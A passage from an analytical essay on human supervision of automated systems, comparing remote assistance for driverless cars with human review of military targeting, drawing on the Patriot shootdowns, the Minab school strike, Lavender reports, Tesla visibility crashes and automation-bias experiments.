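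| Company and connection | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 | 2.1 m |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 | 3.5 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 1.4–1.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 6.9 m |
| Nuro | 200 | 2.8 m |
| Motional, car to assistant | 300 | 4.2 m |
| Motional, assistant to car | 80 | 1.1 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 4.6 m |

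Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst-case figure for delay. Tesla's omission matters more because its staff can drive a car remotely, and the Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour for remote driving, a car moves about 1.3 metres in that time, which is enough to matter when a pedestrian is close by.

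Nobody has established what length of delay is dangerous for remote assistance, where the car keeps driving itself. Distance probably matters less here than Markey's office suggests. The round trip for a question and answer takes about half a second through Waymo's overseas centres and 0.3 seconds through its American ones. If the assistant needs ten seconds to work out what the camera shows, the extra 0.2 seconds hardly changes the total. At 50 km/h the car would travel 139 metres in those ten seconds, so it needs to stop or be able to continue safely without the answer.

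For drones that communicate through satellites, how much the delay matters also depends on the task. A signal relayed by a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes roughly a quarter of a second each way, before any delay from video processing. That delay would be a serious problem for someone steering a drone through trees, but trivial for a commander with an hour to decide whether to attack a warehouse.

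### How many machines one person can supervise

A remote assistant who could answer one car in time may fail if six cars ask at once. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can handle, and estimate it with a short formula:

**Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1**

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then has to spend on it. The extra 1 counts the machine the person is dealing with at that moment.

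If a driverless taxi drives for 30 minutes between requests for help, and each request takes 45 seconds, one assistant could in theory support 41 cars. Outsiders can't do this calculation for real fleets, because the companies in Markey's inquiry withheld how often their staff intervene.

Even with real data, the formula would give only an upper limit, because it assumes that cars need help one at a time, whereas real requests come in clusters. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and calls that average 45 seconds, a car waits an average of 45 seconds for its call to begin if the assistant is busy half the time, and three minutes if the assistant is busy 80% of the time. Sharing requests among a large pool of assistants shortens the wait. A later version of the fan-out formula adds waiting time to interaction time, which lowers the number of machines.

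The number of cars one assistant can support can also drop suddenly. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and every taxi needs help every two minutes, that number falls from 41 to three or four. Waymo's backlog in San Francisco in December 2025 was a problem of this kind. A company that staffs for ordinary demand will have too few assistants when many cars need help at once.

With weapons, an enemy can cause the surge on purpose. An operator might supervise 11 patrol drones that each need a minute of attention every ten minutes, which is exactly the number the fan-out formula allows. If all the drones report a possible target at once, their neglect time drops to almost nothing and the fan-out drops to one.

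What happens to the other ten drones depends on whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it. If each attack needs approval, the drones keep circling and some targets may escape. If the operator has only 30 seconds to veto each strike, the drones attack before the operator can finish checking even the first target. One operator for 11 drones might therefore be reasonable if attacks need approval, but reckless if they go ahead unless vetoed.

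A small attack drone in Ukraine, by contrast, usually needs a crew of several people. The formula can't express that ratio because it assumes that one person is enough to run one machine.

### A strike every 86 seconds

If an air force hits 1,000 targets in 24 hours, it makes one strike every 86 seconds on average. That interval doesn't measure how long someone spent reviewing each target, because reviews can overlap, just as a factory can finish a car every minute while each car takes much longer to build.

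Teams can review targets in parallel. With 40 teams working around the clock, each has about 58 minutes per target, or nearly seven hours if they spread the same work over the week before the attack. The average is a real limit only for someone who must personally approve every target on the day. Even without sleep, that person would have at most 86 seconds for each. Ten commanders sharing the job would each have about 14 minutes per target. So to work out the time available for each decision from the strike rate, we also need to know how many people can give the final approval and how early they may give it.

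American officials have published numbers that are easy to misread in the same way. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in weeks. He said they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later in the statement, he said the time to synchronize targeting in the Middle East command had fallen from weeks to hours.

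These two claims can't describe the same process. The seconds may refer to a step that software performs, such as collecting data on a target, and the hours may refer to coordination between staffs. Neither figure is the time a person spent judging whether a target was lawful. Stanley also said that hundreds of people could work in Maven at once, which is another reason not to divide the day by the number of strikes.

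Militaries review many fixed targets long before a war starts. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes an American target list built over decades and scrutinized by military lawyers. Former officials told him that people would normally check a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

The compound in Minab that contained a school was probably on that list. If so, people had years to find the school, and probably a day or two for a final check, but the strike still went ahead. Having enough time doesn't guarantee that people use it well. The years of preparation may even have added to the risk, because even a thorough review becomes less reliable as a building's use changes. For an old target, how recently someone checked it matters as well as how long they spent.

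Moving targets leave less time for a decision. Suppose analysts expect a mobile rocket launcher to drive away in ten minutes. The weapon needs four minutes to reach it, and the software took one minute to flag it, which leaves five minutes to identify the launcher, look for civilians and get approval. If a campaign's 1,000 strikes include 100 like this, the average of 86 seconds does not measure how carefully people handled those 100.

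A driver who takes too long may crash, but an officer who takes too long to approve a strike usually loses the chance to hit a launcher. People may die if the launcher then fires on a town. For many other targets, though, the attacker sets the deadline and can extend it. A commander who says there is no time for a proper review may mean that the target is about to kill someone, or only that headquarters wants a certain number of strikes by morning.

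### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. In the Longreads excerpt, *Lavender* (2024), one source describes spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to confirm that the person was male.

The report drew on six intelligence officers, but the figure of 20 seconds comes from one of them. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a project at Utrecht University, reproduces more of the quotation, in which the officer recalled handling dozens of targets a day and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

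The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account. It denied using any AI system to identify militants, and said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and did not produce a list of people approved for attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definitions, and that they also require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

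The two sides contradict each other about what the software does and what the army required analysts to check, but less directly about time. The IDF described what its procedures demand but didn't say how long analysts spent on each target, and an officer can rush through even a demanding procedure. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also finds the accounts at least partly compatible, and asks whether anyone did a second round of analysis between the software's first pass and the strike.

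Other press reports are consistent with +972's. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* repeats a statement, which Middle East Eye attributed to an Israeli intelligence office, that it was "not feasible at all" for a person to review every AI-generated target. But these accounts still come from unnamed people. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully assess the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them, but judges that the evidence suggests the IDF used AI in a way that favoured speed over accuracy.

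If the quoted officer's account is accurate, a lack of time doesn't explain the short reviews very well. Reviewing fifty targets at 20 seconds each would have taken about 17 minutes, a small part of a shift. The officer may have had many other duties, or superiors who wanted quick answers.

+972 reported that Lavender had marked 37,000 people at its peak. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 18,500 working hours, or 37 days for 50 analysts working ten hours a day. Half an hour may well be too short to establish that someone is a militant, but the calculation suggests that what was "not feasible" depended on how many analysts commanders chose to assign and how fast they chose to strike.

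### What a quick review can achieve

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that a person reviewing an AI-generated target list during a fast operation can do only a sanity check. They can notice a target that looks obviously wrong but can't go through all the intelligence the software processed. According to the article, the machine saves little time if people repeat its work, but their approval adds little protection if they don't.

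The conflict between speed and human review is real for some judgments but not all, because checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it. Software might search a million images to find one possible weapons store. A person can check whether the building is on a list of hospitals, or whether a recent photograph shows a playground, without repeating that search. A claim that a man is a militant, based on his phone calls and contacts, is much harder to check because the evidence is spread over months of data. Twenty seconds is too short for either check, but ten minutes spent on the right questions about the building could catch a mistake that would kill many people.

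The article is more convincing about what to do when real checking is impossible. It proposes slowing the system or narrowing its task until people can review the results, or admitting that the decision is effectively autonomous and designing the controls to match. It warns that an enemy may not slow down too, though that matters much less for fixed targets.

Speed also came up at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, where witnesses questioned whether human approval is enough. Critics there warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, Oliverio reported. Someone can approve a target as quickly as they can press a button, but to authenticate it they have to establish that it is what the software claims.

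The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held the hearing. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch. In June, Human Rights Watch had called for a moratorium until states take several steps. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes among these steps keeping the speed and scale of military systems "within the cognitive capacities of users".

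Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), addressed to the Senate and House armed services committees, proposed something closer to a legal rule, under which a human operator would have to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This is stricter than the Pentagon's current wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", because it requires approval of each target. But "enough time" is also somewhat vague, and a commander under pressure could decide that 20 seconds was enough.

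A fixed minimum review time would be easier to enforce, but an officer could satisfy it by waiting for a timer to run out. A limit on workload seems more promising for targets that don't pose an immediate threat. If tests showed that a proper review of a certain kind of target took 30 minutes, an analyst could complete at most 16 in an eight-hour shift. A commander who wanted twice as many strikes would then need twice as many trained analysts.

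## Errors in sensors and data

People at a decision point often can't see the target or the road for themselves. They rely on information from sensors, software and earlier analysts, and a mistake at any stage can reach them with no sign that it is wrong. An analyst with half an hour for each target can still approve the wrong building if everything on the screen comes from the same incorrect record.

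### How an error reaches the person

| Error | What the person gets | In weapons | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Nothing, so there is no prompt to look | Radar fails to pick up a low-flying missile | Cameras fail to pick up a stopped lorry in fog |
| Wrong label | A real object with the wrong description | Software marks a friendly aircraft as a missile | Software treats a pedestrian as debris |
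| Out-of-date record | A description that used to be right | A target list includes a barracks that is now a clinic | A map includes a lane that roadworks have closed |
| Deception | False evidence that somebody planted | A wooden copy of a rocket launcher | Stickers that make software misread a stop sign |
| Lost link | Less information than exists, or none | A jammed drone stops sending video | A driverless taxi loses contact with its remote assistant |

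The table leaves out mistakes people make with correct data, such as those by the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* in 1988 and by a Waymo remote assistant in Austin.

An object the system misses is especially hard for a supervisor to catch because no symbol appears on the screen to question. A lost link is obvious when the video goes black, but much harder to notice when the missing information is something the supervisor never expected to receive, such as another analyst's note.

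Well-documented accidents suggest that missed objects and wrong labels are the main errors on the road, though nobody keeps a count that covers both road vehicles and weapons. A car's sensors observe the current scene, so an old map matters less if the cameras can detect the roadworks. Wrong labels are also a serious problem in missile defence. Stale records, lost links and deception matter much more in planned air strikes, because people decide about places they can't see, using records that others may have made years earlier.

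In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its American HIMARS rocket launchers, and Russia fired cruise missiles at them. A good decoy can fool both the software that analyses a drone's video and the officer who watches it. The enemy also learns which decoys work and makes more of them, so an error rate measured in earlier tests may be too low.

People can also deceive driving software. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their image classifier then misclassified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. They tested a research classifier rather than a carmaker's full system, and a driver would still have seen a stop sign.

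The motive to fool sensors is also much weaker on the road. An army that fools its enemy's targeting software saves its own launchers, but someone who puts stickers on a stop sign gains almost nothing and may go to prison. When protesters in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis in 2023, the taxis stopped, which was only a nuisance. A terrorist or a hostile state might have a reason to do worse, but carmakers don't face an opponent who works every day to defeat their sensors.

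### What a second look is worth

A human check reduces errors by an amount that a short formula can estimate:

**Chance of an uncaught error = chance that the machine errs × chance that the person then misses the error**

Suppose software mislabels 1% of objects, or 100 in every 10,000. A person with separate evidence, such as a live view of the object, misses 5% of those errors, so 5 go uncaught. A person who sees only the machine's own display misses half of them, so 50 go uncaught. That is ten times as many uncaught errors with the same software and approval button.

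The figure of one half could easily arise if half of the software's errors leave some trace on the display, such as a track that jumps about, and the other half look normal. If the person misses 5% of the first group and 95% of the second, they miss 50% of all errors. More time and training might help the person catch errors that leave a trace but would do very little about those that look normal.

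The second term in the formula is easy to misjudge because a reviewer who is right about 95% of ordinary cases won't necessarily catch 95% of the machine's errors. The cases the software gets wrong may also confuse people.

Adding more reviewers has the same limitation. If three people each independently miss 5% of errors, about one object in 800,000 gets past the software and all three of them. If all three read the same display and miss the same half of the errors, the rate is still one in 200.

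The Pentagon hasn't published an error rate for Maven, so the rates in this example are invented. If 1% of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first weeks of the Iran war were wrong, that would be 130 wrong targets. Reviewers with separate evidence, assumed to miss 5% of errors, would miss six or seven of them, and reviewers who relied on the display, assumed to miss half, would miss 65.

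### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died.

According to the board of inquiry findings that the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming towards them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence.

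The software wrongly labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were too broad. They covered the many such missiles available around the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, given the known threat from Iraq. It also concluded that the aircraft's transponder, which should have answered the query, had probably failed.

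The battery also lacked much of its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so the crew had a poorer picture of nearby air traffic than they should have had.

They checked the label, but the check couldn't settle the question because neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder replies to an identification query. The lack of a reply is good evidence of a missile only if transponders and the equipment that queries them almost always work. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in its 2005 report on the Patriot that this identification system had performed poorly in the war and that exercises had shown the same weakness many times before.

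On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. An investigation by US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre attributes the mistake to a false missile track. A headquarters saw the track and told the battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without an order.

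The Defense Science Board's figures help explain why a fairly accurate system could make such mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had recognized every missile and mislabelled only one sortie in 5,000 as a missile, it would still have produced about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The missile symbol would therefore have been wrong almost half the time. A crew who knew only that the software was very accurate would have trusted the symbol far too much.

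The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than the crowded skies of 2003, where many aircraft were friendly. It recommended giving operators more control. The earlier calculation suggests that operators would also have needed better information, because even with more authority, they would have had little reason to hold fire based on what their screens showed.

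### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. These changes were visible in satellite images that anyone could obtain. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to the Air Force Times.

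The American target record still described a military building. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command had created the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (summarized in Human Rights Watch, 2026).

The missiles don't seem to have gone astray. In September a UN fact-finding mission rejected the possibility that US forces hit the school by accident while attacking the base, and concluded that they had intentionally targeted the school building (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). That is compatible with an outdated record, because officers can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school.

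#### The note and the warnings

At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The central database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry.

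In the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), a US official similarly said that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. The outdated record therefore remained because of a lost link unrelated to jamming.

Senior commanders also bypassed general alerts that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts appeared in the platform staff used to develop targets and called for them to verify old intelligence again.

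Anonymous officials made these claims, and the Pentagon hasn't confirmed them. If the claims are true, the missing note matters less than it seems. The alerts wouldn't have shown that the building was a school, but an officer who responded by checking a recent satellite image could have found out.

Other checks were weak or missing. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office responsible for updating them, told the Associated Press that people there knew the lists were out of date, and that the work stopped when Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office. Two Israeli officials told the Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked the target with Israel's military. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it's unclear whether the command used an optional process for checking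 the intelligence behind them.

Military lawyers also review the targets of American strikes. As Just Security points out, a lawyer who relied on the Defense Intelligence Agency's classification would not have discovered that it was wrong. In terms of the earlier calculation, that lawyer's approval would have added no separate evidence.

#### The dispute over AI

The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI or other data-processing software was to blame. According to Just Security, officials called an AI error unlikely. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that several media reports, citing US officials, blamed over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings.

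Accounts of what the software did also differ. The Decoder says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target.

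AI isn't needed to explain the original mistake, since the record had been wrong for about ten years. The United States also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map. But software may have helped spread the error in the record, for example by suggesting the building to officers or by displaying an old entry just like a new one. Just Security warns that a system like Maven could have given the entry "a false aura of analytical confidence". No public evidence settles whether this happened.

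Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use, which suggests that it did these things badly before, or not at all. It still can't correct the official databases, so an analyst who sees a flag has to get someone else to fix the record.

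Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties in past operations often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He fears that AI that only copies existing military tasks will spread such errors faster, and thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. After Minab, the military completed two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week. Cohen reports that by early July it hadn't ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence. A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation was meant to replace this stage. But Central Command restricted access to that investigation's interviews, so officers planning further strikes had less chance to learn which other records might have the same fault.

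#### The death toll and the unpublished findings

The published death counts differ:

| Source of the count | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Airwars, a conflict research group | 157 people identified by name, including 123 children; total between 157 and 168 |
| O'Connor | 156, including 120 children |
| Iranian state media, as Associated Press reported | 168 |
| Iranian state media, as Cohen reported | 168 children and 14 adults |
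| Iranian authorities, as Human Rights Watch reported | At least 175 |

One report gives 168 as the total number of dead and another gives it as the number of children killed, which may be a simple mix-up. The toll was hard to verify because foreign reporters mostly couldn't enter Iran, the government shut down the internet, and the explosions left many remains unrecognizable. Airwars's count is the best supported by public evidence because it is based on individual names, though its lower figure is a minimum.

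Cohen reported that Central Command received the investigation's findings in April. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

In October 2024 the American road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Level 2 system, then called Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. In one crash, in Arizona in November 2023, a Tesla driving towards a low sun hit and killed a woman who had stopped to help after an earlier accident.

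NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. By then it covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one.

Tesla's software is supposed to detect when its cameras can't see well and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the cameras produced poor images, and the software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before the impact. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has been updating the software that detects poor visibility, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

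Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is not a useful crash rate, because most of those vehicles spend little time in thick fog with the system switched on. The figures also leave out every case in which a driver noticed the danger and braked in time to prevent a crash.

The driver can look through the windscreen, which provides better independent evidence than the Patriot crew had. But human eyes and cameras both need visible light, so glare or fog can impair both at once.

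Suppose that in clear weather the software misses 1% of hazards and the driver misses 5% of those, so 0.05% go unnoticed by both. In glare, the software misses 5% and the driver misses 40% of those, so 2% go unnoticed. That is 40 times the rate in clear weather, because the software's miss rate is five times as high and the driver's is eight times as high. If a tenth of all hazards occur in glare, both miss about 0.25% of hazards overall. Multiplying the software's average miss rate by the driver's would give 0.12%, about half the true rate.

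A different kind of sensor can reduce this overlap. Radar works through fog and glare, though it has weaknesses, such as difficulty telling a stopped car from a metal sign. Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in 2021 and relying on cameras, while Waymo's driverless cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

### What people could see for themselves

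The Patriot crew had the least independent evidence. It was night, the aircraft was far away, and apart from their screen they had only an unreliable electronic query and a radio link through another battery. The Tesla drivers could see the road directly, but sometimes not well enough.

Being close to the scene is a poor measure of how well someone can check a machine. The officers who planned the Minab strike were by far the furthest from what they were judging, yet they had access to the best independent evidence. They could have looked at recent satellite images or searched for the school's website.

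People can also recognize that their information is poor without knowing what is wrong with it. A driver who can't see a stopped car in fog can still see the fog and slow down before any alert. The commanders in the Iran war reportedly had warnings that their records were old, and could have postponed strikes on fixed buildings until someone checked new images.

The Patriot crew had no such low-risk precaution. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's track would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it. But if the symbol had been right, the crew could have been killed while they waited.

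## How well people check and overrule machines

Even with enough time and good evidence, a person can approve a machine's mistake or reject its correct answer. The main causes are misplaced trust, fading attention and loss of skill, and all three can get worse as the machine improves.

### Trust, attention and skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It produces errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. For example, an officer might approve a strike because software labelled a clinic as a barracks. It also produces errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A driver might not brake for a stopped lorry, for instance, because the car hasn't beeped.

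A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Checking less in that case is not irrational, because someone who has checked 500 correct answers has learned that checking is usually wasted effort and has no way of knowing that answer 501 is wrong.

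People can also trust a machine too much and too little in the same task. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction, yet still gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own accuracy. The best policy in that experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send people the uncertain ones. This policy would be dangerous for targeting, because an outdated record like the one behind the Minab strike could produce a confident wrong answer that no person would check.

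Attention fades during long monitoring even when people are trying hard. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying radar operators, had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report occasional double jumps. The task resembles a missile defence crew's work on a quiet night. Participants missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

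People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. Participants missed 7% of the target objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A very accurate machine makes few errors, so each one is harder for the person checking it to catch.

The third problem is loss of skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments, which are the skills a supervisor needs most. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies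 before the clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss a related worry, that soldiers who leave ethical judgments to software may gradually lose the ability to make them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. The argument rests on an analogy with muscles that weaken without use, and would be hard to test without following soldiers for years.

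### When to overrule

A person should stop a machine when the expected harm of letting it continue is greater than the expected harm of stopping it:

**Stop if: chance the machine is wrong × harm of a miss > chance it is right × harm of a false alarm**

Here a miss means letting a wrong action go ahead, and a false alarm means stopping a right one. Rearranging the formula gives the amount of doubt that justifies stopping:

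**Stop if the chance of error is above: harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a miss + harm of a false alarm)**

The table applies this to five situations. Its figures are invented except for three death tolls: the two crew of the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down, the 290 people on the Iranian airliner that USS *Vincennes* shot down, and the 37 sailors who died when Iraqi missiles hit USS *Stark* in 1987.

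| What the machine or weapon is about to do | Expected deaths from a miss | Expected deaths from a false alarm | Stop if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at a track that may be a friendly two-seat jet | 2 | 37 | 95% |
| Fire at a track that may be a full airliner | 290 | 37 | 11% |
| Strike a building that will still be there tomorrow | 50 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Strike a rocket launcher that may be about to fire | 50 | 10 | 17% |
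| Drive on towards an unclear shape in the road | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |

When a track may be an incoming missile, wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire can both be terrible, so the threshold depends heavily on what else the track might be. The first two rows also assume that a missile will certainly hit if the crew holds fire. If the crew can wait 20 seconds and still fire, waiting is much less risky, and weaker doubts are enough to justify it.

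Stopping a planned strike over a false alarm usually only delays it, so a 1% chance that the building is a school is reason enough to check again. Needless braking by a car usually does little harm, though the risk is much greater with a lorry close behind on a wet motorway.

The table counts all deaths equally. Many people think soldiers should accept some risk to themselves to avoid killing civilians, and the laws of war support this view to some extent. Giving civilian deaths more weight for this reason would lower the threshold for the airliner.

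When the threshold for intervening is low, most justified interventions will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose software is wrong about 10 targets in 1,000, and a reviewer correctly judges 90% of both the right and the wrong ones. The reviewer will object to 9 of the 10 wrong targets and 99 of the 990 right ones, so only one objection in twelve catches a real error. If the targets are buildings that could be struck a day later, all 108 objections were still worth making. A commander who sees that eleven in twelve were mistaken may conclude that the reviewer is too cautious, and a reviewer who knows this will object less often.

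### Experiments with advice on targets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice that they thought came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

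People who knew almost nothing about AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

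Many participants had good reason to take advice and switch, though, because they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, they estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the comparison group an 18.2% chance.

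The cadets also made better use of what they knew about the adviser. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public's rate hardly differed between the two cases.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they conclude that people distrust algorithms far more often than they trust them too much. The counts make this doubtful. The cadets completed 1,180 of the easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520. The comparison covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, although the paper describes it as limited to advice that contradicted the first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the advice.

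The lower rate of following wrong advice is stronger evidence, but it comes from students on an introductory course rather than officers choosing targets. The study also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants could revise their answers only after getting advice.

Experiments with serving personnel also point towards distrust. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap, and the researchers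 found no automation bias.

This seems to conflict with the account of the officer who told +972 about reviewing targets in 20 seconds. Both could be accurate, because people in an experiment know they are being studied and don't have a commander waiting for dozens of approvals. A lower approval rate also doesn't prove better checking. Someone who distrusts all AI recommendations will reject good ones as well as bad, and extra detail could make a wrong target more convincing.

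In 2024, Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian cadets short videos from the viewpoint of someone operating a remote gun. A person approached, carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and the cadets decided whether to fire. Some videos had labels that imitated the output of AI software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

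Wrong labels didn't mislead the cadets, which is good, but correct labels didn't help them either, and they badly needed help. Under a standard logistic model, the published results imply that with the sharper footage in one set of videos, cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle but only 29% of the time when the person had a camera. The cadets often shot someone who posed no threat, even when the label was correct. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

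### Watching a car drive

A driver supervising a Level 2 car has to monitor it for long periods, during which it rarely makes errors. In 2020 MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, reported on 20 drivers who each used a car with driver assistance for a month. Those whose cars could steer within a lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention at the end of the month as at the start.

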